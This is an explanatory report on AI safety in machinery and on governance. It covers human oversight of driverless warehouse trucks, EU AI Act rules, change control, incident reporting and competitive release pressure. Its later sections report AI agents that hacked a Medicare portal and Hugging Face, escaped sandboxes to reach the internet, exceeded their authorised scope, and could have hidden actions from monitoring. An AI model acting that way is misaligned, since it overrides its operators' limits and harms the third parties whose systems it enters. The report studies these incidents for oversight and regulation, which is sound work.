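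In September, TRADESAFE, an American company that sells lockout devices and other safety equipment, polled 514 US workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades. *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (EHS Today, October 2026) reported that 36 percent of the workers had seen errors in AI-generated safety documents, such as missing steps or outdated requirements. Twenty percent had seen an adverse outcome linked to such an error.

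In Human Resources Director's *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026), 11 percent of workers reported near misses, 7 percent minor injuries and 3 percent serious injuries. Three percent of 514 is about 15 people, and some of them may have described the same accident. The figures rely on workers' own judgment that a document caused the harm, and they don't show whether documents written by people cause less harm. The sponsor also sells products to companies that worry about safety.

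Among the 399 respondents who knew how their workplace produced safety documents, 51 percent said it used generative AI to help write them. The answers about review differ widely by job.

| Respondents | Reported independent review of AI-written documents |
|---|---|
| Company leaders | 74% |
| Supervisors and managers | 52% |
| Frontline workers | 36% |
| Safety professionals | 23% |

Herbert Post, TRADESAFE's vice president, suggests that leaders may know about reviews that others do not see. But safety professionals, who would be expected to do the reviewing, reported it least. Some of them may not have known whether a review took place. A company can find out by picking ten recent procedures and asking who checked each one against the actual machine.

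Only 18 percent of workers said their workplace had a formal policy on who is accountable for errors in such documents. Post wants a named person to sign each procedure. This would help if that person had time to walk through the steps at the machine, but without that time, signing could become another approval given out of habit.

### Article 14 and the draft guidelines

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for signs of trouble and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to ignore or override the output, and to stop the system safely. The Article also requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias.

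This is a sensible list of abilities, but Article 14 does not specify how quickly an overseer must be able to act or how often they should catch a mistake. Knowing about automation bias would not give the truck driver another half-second to react. The Article's only numerical requirement for overseers is for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

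Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a high-risk system remains high-risk even if a human is involved. LexBlog quotes the draft as saying that a system cannot be exempted "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Mondaq explains that, under the draft, high-risk systems need human oversight to comply.

Human involvement may still help a provider show that a system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, and so qualifies for the exemption in Article 6(3), which covers some systems with uses listed in Annex III. For instance, a program that puts job applications into a common format for a recruiter might qualify, but one that ranks the applicants would have a much weaker case, even if the recruiter approved every ranking.

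The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) deal only with classification and are not binding. The Commission plans separate guidelines on how to meet the requirements. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), three of the draft standards for the Act were open to public enquiry in May. Their subjects were risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, not human oversight.

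Article 14's requirements should apply to the warehouse trucks through the planned delegated act on machinery. In any case, the company would be wise to write down how long its overseers need to respond and how long they have before the hazard causes harm.

### Oversight that can work

People can oversee a machine well when it can safely wait for their answer. The warehouse company could apply the lesson of the Cruise accident by letting a truck brake on its own but requiring a supervisor to approve its next movement.

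It would have to limit the supervisors' workload. Suppose all 200 trucks are running, each stops once an hour, and each approval takes 30 seconds. That adds up to 100 minutes of work every hour. Two supervisors would each be busy for 50 minutes of the hour and would soon be tempted to approve without looking. Four would each be busy for 25. The supervisors also need a better view than the network had. If they see only the same camera image, a person hidden behind the load will be hidden from them too.

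Process plants already have guidance on this kind of workload. EEMUA 191, a widely used guide to alarm systems, treats an average of about one alarm every ten minutes as manageable in normal operation. For cars, UN Regulation No. 157 gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a request to take over. The slowest drivers in the simulator study would need longer, but the car starts to stop itself if the driver doesn't respond in time.

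A company can also help by changing how it presents advice, for example by asking an engineer to choose a setting before showing the machine's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* cites some research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and some in which they reduced it when checking the machine's answer was easier than doing the task alone. For a valve setting, a chart of the last hour's flow and the permitted limits would probably be more useful than a paragraph of reasons.

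Operators need practice to keep their skills. Bainbridge suggests letting them control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or using a simulator. Operators used to adjust the ENEOS column about once every 15 minutes, so half an hour of manual control would give them only two adjustments. An eight-hour manual shift each month would give them about 32, but would use some extra steam. Operators need a realistic simulator to practise fast responses. They also have to practise general ways of solving problems, since nobody can simulate an unknown fault.

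Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, apply Bainbridge's idea to training, procedures and design, which can also worsen the problems they are meant to solve. Bainbridge gives the example of companies that train operators to follow instructions, then expect them to use their own judgment in emergencies the instructions do not cover.

### Measuring the overseer

No published standard for AI in machinery or process plants sets the share of a machine's wrong decisions that a human overseer must catch, or specifies how to measure the drop in the share caught after months without a machine mistake. A supplier can therefore claim human oversight as a precaution without giving its failure rate, although the supplier would have to give one for a brake.

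The warehouse company could measure how often supervisors approve dangerous restarts by mixing recordings of them, with a person close to the truck, into the supervisors' normal requests. If the supervisors wrongly approved none of 300 varied recordings, the rule of three would support an upper bound of 1 percent on their miss rate for scenes like those. At five recordings a shift, the test would take 60 shifts.

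Bainbridge warns that operators will stop trusting a computer if someone artificially raises its failure rate. The company should therefore tell supervisors about the test in advance and identify each recording as soon as they have answered. Supervisors who know about the test may be more careful than usual, so the company should keep it running permanently. It should also repeat the count after a long period without real mistakes, when supervisors' attention is most likely to have slipped.

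## Controlling changes and reporting incidents after the handover

The warehouse company approved one version of a network for one kind of truck and one rack layout. All three can change within months. If nobody checks the changes against the assurance case, the trucks will keep working under an approval that no longer covers them.

### How an approval goes out of date

The company can undermine its own approval without changing the trucks. If it moves some racks so that a person can step out 2.5 metres ahead of a truck instead of 3, a truck that needs 1 metre to stop has 0.75 seconds to start braking instead of one second. The people who moved the racks may not know about the one-second limit.

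The supplier makes changes too. It may retrain the network after a miss at another customer's site, or replace a camera that is no longer on sale. A company that uses an AI model over the internet has even less control, because the provider can replace the model without changing the product's name.

According to a National Academies committee, most industry-specific safety rules already require manufacturers or operators to track versions, and to retest and recertify a system after a change. The committee expects that these rules will need to expand for machine learning, for example to cover regular model updates and expected changes in the system's surroundings.

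### A change procedure for the trucks

Before the first update, the company and its supplier should agree on what must not change, what may change within limits, and which tests to repeat.

| Change | Rule | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit, scanner distance or braking logic | Frozen until someone reassesses the whole safety function | Stopping distances and the full safety assessment |
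| New type of camera | Frozen in the same way | All tests of the network, and braking trials |
| Network retrained for the same task and site | Allowed if it passes tests agreed beforehand | Recorded encounters, results for each posture, and trials with dummies |
| New racks or uniforms | Allowed after a check by the person responsible for the assurance case | Distances at rack ends, or images of the new uniforms |
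| New route-planning software | Allowed | Number of encounters per truck over the next month |

The version number should cover more than the network. If the supplier changes the program that shrinks each image before the network receives it, a distant person may become too small to detect, even though the network hasn't changed.

A trial on a few trucks is a useful precaution but weak evidence. Ten trucks together work about 400 hours and meet about four pedestrians a week. After four weeks without a miss, the company could not rule out a miss rate of 17 percent. The trial would mainly reveal gross faults, such as a camera that stops sending images.

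Installing a new version can wait for a signature, but shift supervisors should be able to restore the previous version immediately, without asking the supplier. The previous version is not always safe, though. If the supplier retrained the network because the staff had new uniforms, the old version may fail to detect people wearing them, and the supervisor will have to slow or stop the trucks.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

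The most developed scheme of this kind is for medical devices. In December 2022 the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. A manufacturer may make the changes in an approved plan without applying again, but a significant change outside the plan generally needs a new application. The FDA published its final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

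The plan has three parts. The first describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make. For example, the manufacturer of a program that marks suspected strokes on brain scans might propose retraining the network on images from two more makes of scanner. The second part is a protocol for carrying out those changes. It covers how the manufacturer will collect new data, retrain the program, test it against set pass marks, and deliver the update to users. The third part assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. The device must keep its intended use, so a plan could not turn a program for adult scans into one for children's scans.

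A truck supplier could copy much of this. The pass marks are probably the most valuable part, because the manufacturer has to set them in advance. A plan for the pedestrian detector might allow retraining on images from new warehouses, as long as the miss rate does not rise for any posture or lighting condition.

Other parts would carry over less easily. The FDA can refuse a plan, but a factory may have only its supplier's promise and its own engineers to rely on. An outside assessor could take the agency's role if the purchase contract provided for one. Hospitals often find out later whether a patient had a stroke, but when a pedestrian steps out of a truck's way, no later diagnosis shows whether the truck's decision was correct. The National Academies also point out that machine learning in medical imaging commonly advises a practitioner who remains responsible for the patient. Nobody reviews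 the truck's decision before it brakes, so its plan would need stricter tests.

The EU AI Act similarly allows for planned changes. When a high-risk system keeps learning after its sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The EU also exempts models sold before the duties begin, but a significant design change ends the exemption and makes a conformity assessment necessary. A lift maker with an exempt model might therefore postpone an improvement that would make the lift safer.

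American regulators are trying a different arrangement for driverless taxis. In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) exempted a Zoox vehicle from parts of eight federal safety standards. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) explains that NHTSA may issue operating authorisations and expand them as the technology matures. Under an FDA plan, by contrast, the manufacturer works within limits the regulator approved in advance. The warehouse company could combine the two methods by running each new version at 1 metre per second until it had enough evidence to raise the limit to 2.

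### How much evidence survives an update

Suppose the fleet has completed 3 million hours without failing to detect a pedestrian, enough to show fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. The supplier then installs a retrained network.

A strict assessor would count none of the earlier hours, because retraining can alter every parameter. A network that learns to find crouching workers may get worse at finding people in dark coats. But on this view a regularly updated network can never meet the target. If the supplier retrains it every six months, no version runs for more than 200,000 hours, and the lowest failure rate the company could claim is 15 per million hours, which is too high even for SIL 1.

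Counting all of the hours is justified only if the update cannot affect the braking decision, for instance because it changes only the format of the maintenance records. A supplier might want to count them all because the new network has the same design, more training data and a better average score, but the network could still make mistakes that the old one did not.

The company can also keep relying on the old network's record by running both networks and braking when either detects a person. As long as the truck's computer can run both in time, the truck will still brake for anyone the old network detects. It will also make more needless stops.

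Without the old network as a backup, recordings are the best basis for a position in between. If the company kept video of all 30,000 encounters, the supplier can run the new network on it. If the new network detects every person in time to brake, the rule of three supports a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 for encounters like those. The company would then recover most of the value of 7.5 years of encounters in a few days of computing.

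This works only if the supplier has not trained the new network on the same recordings. If it needs half of them for training, the other 15,000 support an upper bound of 1 in 5,000, twice the permitted rate. Staging another 15,000 varied encounters would take 150 days at 100 a day. The recordings must also include everyone who came near a truck, including people the old network missed. The recordings become weaker evidence each time the supplier uses them to choose between versions, and they show the old racks and uniforms.

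Choosing a percentage by feel, such as counting half the old hours, has no such justification. In 2020, Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini and two colleagues studied cases where a supposedly better version replaces old software. They found that even an assessor who is certain of the improvement will be too optimistic if they treat the old version's record as the starting point for the new one. After a routine retraining, the company could reasonably keep the evidence about the brake and the wiring, which have not changed, and rebuild the evidence about the network from recordings and staged trials.

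### Recording what the machine did

The NTSB could reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in Tempe because Uber's car had stored its sensor data and each change in how it classified the pedestrian. To do the same for a truck, an investigator needs the camera images, the network's output and confidence, the version number, the speed, the scanner reading and the command to the brake, all timed by one clock. The supplier must also keep every version of the network. An investigator can then run the version the truck was using on the stored images and alter them, for example by lightening a dark coat, to see which details change the output.

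Storing everything is expensive. At ten images a second and 100 kilobytes an image, the fleet would produce about 1.4 million gigabytes a year. A truck could instead keep the images from its most recent week of work, about 144 gigabytes, and permanently save those taken around any event of interest.

If the truck saves video only when the network detects someone, it will delete the video of people the network missed, which an investigator needs most. The scanner, the stop button and an impact sensor should each be able to trigger a recording. With a week of video available, a worker can also report a near miss the next day, before the video is deleted.

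In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the social scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", modelled on aircraft flight recorders, to store sensor data and the robot's internal state. Such a recorder would be harder to build for a machine that keeps learning, because an investigator would need the network's parameters as they were at the moment of the accident. Perlo and colleagues note that rules for robots fit continuously learning systems badly.

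A recorder is also of limited use if only the manufacturer can read it. Aviation has common requirements for recorders and independent investigators who know how to use them. After a warehouse accident, the data may be in the truck maker's own format, leaving the truck maker to interpret it. Workers may object to constant filming, which the company could partly address by banning the use of the video for discipline and restricting who may watch it.

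### Who has to report what

Existing reporting duties have different triggers. The table compares NHTSA's standing order on automated vehicles, as amended in June 2025, with Article 73 of the AI Act and OSHA's rule for employers.

| | NHTSA's standing order | EU AI Act, Article 73 | OSHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Vehicle makers and operators named in the order | Provider of the high-risk system | Employer |
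| Main triggers | Crash on a public road with a death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a struck pedestrian or cyclist | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Death, hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye |
| Link to the system | In use within 30 seconds of the crash | Caused the harm, or probably did | None needed |
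| Deadline | Five days; monthly for less serious driverless crashes | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | 8 hours for a death; 24 for the rest |

Under NHTSA's order, a company must report a serious crash whether or not the automation was to blame. This avoids an argument about the cause before anyone has investigated. A provider under the AI Act has more discretion to conclude that its system was not involved, although it may submit an incomplete first report and complete it later.

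The provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. A supplier that keeps every version of its network can withdraw a faulty one from the trucks and still have it available for the investigators.

Makers of high-risk machinery should get similar duties through the delegated act due by August 2028. The European Commission must also publish guidance by 2 September 2027 on plans for monitoring high-risk systems after their sale. The guidance will include a voluntary template.

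OSHA has the shortest deadlines and collects the least information about software. Employers use its injury form to report what the employee was doing, what happened, and which object or substance caused the harm. They can answer completely and truthfully with "struck by an industrial truck" and not mention software. Nobody can count the injuries that involved a neural network, or compare versions of the network, unless employers chose to add those details.

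All three systems also mostly cover harm that has already happened. Suppose the fleet is ten times more dangerous than its target and fails to detect four pedestrians a year. If 1 in 20 of them is badly hurt, the authorities would hear of a serious injury about once every five years. The company therefore needs its own record of near misses, and its contract should require the supplier to report failures at other warehouses within days.

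### A breach that took 83 days to report

An incident in Australia shows how a report can be late even when the records exist. In June 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, assigned an agent to research medical spending. The agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and opened non-public files.

The Australian government later gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and messages about the case. Most of the following dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which describes those documents.

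| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has documented the breach | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's security staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency takes the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
| The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 92 |
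| The government tells the public | 24 September | 97 |

The agent had found a way to run commands on the server through its public page without a password. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the government described the direct effects as minor.

For the first 54 days, OpenAI had records of the agent's actions but failed to look at them. It found the breach only in a retrospective review covering billions of training and evaluation runs. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was using about 7,000 processors to search some 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations worldwide.

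A reporting deadline would have helped shorten the 29 days between 12 August and OpenAI's email. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but he now thinks it is better to give partial information early. A 15-day limit like the one in the AI Act, counted from 12 August, would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before the email.

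The remaining delay was on the Australian side. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public that staff checked once a day, and the portal stayed online for five days after the email arrived. A deadline therefore needs a named recipient who can act at any hour. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) adds that the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had missed the breach. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email.

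Early information can be wrong, which is the best argument for OpenAI's caution. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, published soon after the announcement, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the agent's contact with three other Australian websites "entirely normal". The documents released later show that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them. By October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data within at least five government websites, some of it non-public. But a first notice with the time, the address and the method would have been enough for the portal's operator to take it offline, and OpenAI could have sent corrections later.

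### What Australia plans to require

No rule required OpenAI to report the breach. According to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that they could choose whether to report, and said they would welcome a legal duty to do so. OpenAI had said in September that the industry lacked a clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour during training, evaluation and use, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

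A parliamentary committee gave the government its first advice on 12 October. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) describes a proposal to place independent experts inside leading AI companies, where they would report safety findings and incidents. This could shorten the first delay as well as the second, since they might find a breach the company had not looked for. But with billions of runs to examine, they would depend heavily on the company's own search tools.

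On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate official review, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said they included mandatory reporting. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published text only asks officials to consider reporting within a set time, with no starting date. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government also plans to create a regulator that can impose significant penalties, and to introduce its legislation in 2027. The government has not published the full review.

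The committee's final report has 46 recommendations, none of which is yet law. They include clear deadlines for reporting incidents, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The committee also wants to stop regulators from penalising a company based on what it must disclose about possible unauthorised activity. This should make companies more willing to report before they know how bad an incident is. Regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on the evidence they found.

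## Deciding when to release while competitors move

Most of the safety work described so far takes time, and a company that does it can lose customers to one that doesn't. A truck maker that stages 30,000 encounters at 100 a day delays its sales by 300 days. People therefore often argue that competition leads companies to release products before the safety work is done, because each company cuts its testing for fear that the others will.

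### Two truck makers

Suppose two companies make similar driverless trucks. Each can release its trucks now or wait a year to collect evidence about its pedestrian detector. The table gives one company's profit in millions of euros, using invented figures.

| The company's choice | The other waits | The other releases |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 6 | 2 |
| Release now | 8 | 4 |
| Release now, with an expected liability of 3 | 5 | 1 |

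Without liability, each company earns more by releasing, whatever the other does. It earns 8 instead of 6 if the other waits, and 4 instead of 2 if the other releases. So both release and earn 4 each, although each would have earned 6 if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither company is reckless, and the profits don't count the harm to injured pedestrians.

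Now suppose a company that releases without evidence can expect to pay 3 in damages and fines. If the other company waits, releasing earns 5 and waiting earns 6. If the other releases, releasing earns 1 and waiting earns 2. Waiting is now the better choice whatever the other company does. Any expected cost above 2 would have this effect, because without damages and fines, releasing earns 2 more than waiting in either case.

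The expected cost is the amount a company might have to pay, multiplied by the chance of paying it. A 10 percent chance of paying €30 million has an expected cost of €3 million. If injured workers could seldom prove what a truck's network had done, the chance might fall to 5 percent and the expected cost to €1.5 million, making release profitable again. Good accident records can therefore influence a company's decision before any accident happens. A court must also be able to judge whether the company had enough evidence, which is hard when no standard defines "enough".

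The companies might also restrain each other if they compete again with every new model. Suppose each company waits only if the other has always waited, and releases early in every round after the other first does so. A company that releases early first gains 2 in that round and loses 2 in every later one. Waiting is the better choice if the chance of another round is always more than one half. But this works only if each company can see whether the other did its tests.

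### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among several teams to build the first very powerful AI. It includes three factors missing from the example of the two truck makers: the number of competitors, how much they dislike losing to one another, and what they know about each other.

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When e is 1, a rival's success is therefore as bad for a team as a disaster.

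If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety of size ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is about εse/μ. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds a risk of ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

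s = μ/(en)

If this is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar results for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas with μ = 2, which means the largest possible gap in capability between teams is twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If everyone knows all of them |
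|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk in every column here, although adding teams can reduce it when they know only their own capability and capability matters enough. Risk also depends on what teams know. A leader cuts safety to stay ahead if it knows a rival is close behind, but can be careful if it knows the rival is far behind. Teams that know only their own capability cut safety when they are weak.

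This result is awkward for AI companies, which regularly publish test scores showing how capable their models are. The information in Armstrong and colleagues' model is about capability, so the result isn't an argument for hiding accidents or safety tests. They also point out that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements.

The percentages illustrate the model and are not forecasts. The model assumes that there is a single prize and that neither courts nor customers can punish a careless winner. A truck maker that comes second can still sell trucks, so the model describes the truck market badly. It better describes competition between AI laboratories, if the first to build a very powerful system would gain a lasting advantage.

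### How rivals can cooperate

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), then at OpenAI, accept that competition can make companies spend too little on safety, but treat this as a problem companies can solve together. They expect the usual incentives to make products safe to be weaker for AI, partly because customers can rarely judge how safe a complex system is. Harm can also fall on people who didn't buy the product, such as the staff who walk among the trucks.

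Five conditions make cooperation more likely in their account. Each corresponds to part of the truck makers' choice.

| Condition | What changes for the truck makers |
|---|---|
| High trust | Each is more confident that the other will wait |
| Shared upside | Both earn more than 6 if both wait |
| Low exposure | A company that waits alone earns more than 2 |
| Low advantage | A company that releases alone earns less than 8 |
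| Shared downside | Both earn less than 4 if both release |

With the original profits, trust doesn't help, because a company earns more by releasing even if it is certain the other will wait. Now suppose large customers refuse to buy trucks without evidence, which cuts the profit from releasing while the other waits to 5. A company should then wait if it is more than two-thirds sure the other will. If customers also reserve some orders for late arrivals, which raises the profit from waiting while the other releases from 2 to 3, a company should wait if it is even slightly more than half sure.

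Askell and colleagues suggest correcting mistaken beliefs about rivals, working together on research, opening development to outside oversight, and rewarding companies that follow safety standards. They also doubt that being first is always an advantage. A later company can learn from the leader's mistakes and may face clearer rules, and some studies find that latecomers often do better. If so, companies have less reason to race. They also warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can encourage them to behave that way.

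### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing the 346 people on board. Both had flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down based on a single sensor, although each aircraft had two. On the first flight, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counteract it. The crashes show that schedule pressure can contribute to fatal accidents even in an industry with strict standards and a regulator that approves every design. They are not evidence about neural networks, because engineers wrote MCAS's rules by hand.

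The main congressional inquiry produced *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure first among the inquiry's five main findings. Boeing was competing with the Airbus A320neo, and the inquiry found "extensive efforts to cut costs" and keep to the schedule, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Rick Larsen, who chaired the aviation subcommittee, said senior managers had put countdown clocks in conference rooms, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*. A separate whistleblower report for the Senate Commerce Committee described "relentless" schedule pressure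 on production staff and said specialist engineers' warnings went unheeded.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates part of its certification work to manufacturers, so some Boeing employees checked Boeing's aircraft on the FAA's behalf. The House inquiry found cases in which these employees had not told the agency about possible safety problems, and others in which FAA managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the rules. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, replied that the aircraft "was compliant and not safe", as Good Morning America reported.

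These findings are good evidence that Boeing pressured its staff and that the checks on its work were too weak, but they cannot show what Boeing would have done without a rival. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also blamed faulty assumptions about how pilots would respond, which a company with no competitors could have made.

Regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX after two crashes, and the grounding, which lasted 20 months in the United States, cost the company billions of dollars. The threat of such losses hadn't prevented the crashes. Liability can deter a company only if it estimates the risk realistically, and managers under pressure to meet a schedule may not want to hear a realistic estimate.

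### The dispute over machinery in the EU

Competition can also affect the rules. In 2026 the EU removed machinery from the part of the AI Act that applies directly to products, and machinery makers and trade unions disagreed about whether it should do so.

The industry argued that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation would regulate the same machine twice. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing while the text was still provisional, describe the aim as one system based mainly on machinery law, with an equivalent level of protection. Removing duplicate paperwork could leave engineers more time for testing. It would probably help small manufacturers most, because they have fewer sales to spread the cost over. According to the trade union confederation ETUC in Social Europe, parts of the industry lobbied for the change in a wider push for European competitiveness.

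The ETUC replies that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, so there was no need to remove machinery from it. It wants a clear timetable for copying the safeguards into machinery law, and a role for unions and workplace safety experts. The unions also propose making the law easier to update, in answer to those in industry who may argue that AI changes too fast for legislation.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The industry objects to having two procedures, and the unions fear losing some protections. A single procedure with all the AI Act's safeguards would meet both objections, so what the Commission's text requires matters more than which law contains it.

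The dispute is only weak evidence that competition takes priority over safety. Manufacturers did appeal to competitiveness, but the late standards also gave lawmakers a practical reason to delay. A rule that covers every machine sold in Europe doesn't put a careful manufacturer at a disadvantage there, though it may in markets with looser rules.

### AI laboratories without a product standard

AI laboratories have had no product safety standard for deciding when a model is safe enough to train or release. Several wrote their own policies instead. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, explains that these policies name capabilities that would make a model too dangerous without further precautions. The company commits to stop scaling or deploying a model that reaches those capabilities if its precautions are inadequate.

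Anthropic had promised to pause in this way whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old promise committed the company to accept the 2 if a rival released. Under the new policy, it can wait when waiting puts it at little disadvantage, but a promise is most needed when the disadvantage is large.

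In July, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards, the incident and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused some of its training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI still began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

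Later that month a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

This second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI says it dealt with the flaws before it resumed training on 1 October.

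METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

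Other laboratories besides OpenAI held back. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer, and Meta delayed a model over safety and security concerns. A company can evidently slow down during a race. But both of OpenAI's pauses followed an incident, and OpenAI alone decided when to end them.

### The employees' letter and the White House accord

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The statement shows that people close to these decisions believed the pressure was real, but it doesn't measure its strength.

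The companies cannot simply agree to wait together. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down, and the leaders of three rival laboratories replied the same day that they agreed. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that each company may slow down on its own, but that competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to do so. This is only an allegation, but the risk of such a case could discourage the cooperation that Askell and colleagues recommend. Amodei had suggested that the government could mediate talks between the companies, or at least enable them.

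The White House offered something weaker, a voluntary accord. Six companies signed the one-page document on 29 September, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). They agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have independent board members review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement. It adds that a government task force is considering whether existing liability law could hold AI companies accountable. If it can, releasing without evidence would become more expensive even if no new standard is written.

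The companies have since agreed to have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These dates make it easier to see whether a company has done anything, but they don't settle what the standards should contain or what happens to a company that misses a deadline.

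### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, so it had new shareholders who might object.

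Not all competitors waited. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, says that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

The two-firm example doesn't explain why a company would accept such a delay. One possible reason is that caution brings benefits that the example's profits don't include. Amodei says many people have joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that rivals became interested in the same practices once recruits told them this was why they had joined. The blogger Zvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company that stays near the front to set an example also gives its rivals a reason to go faster.

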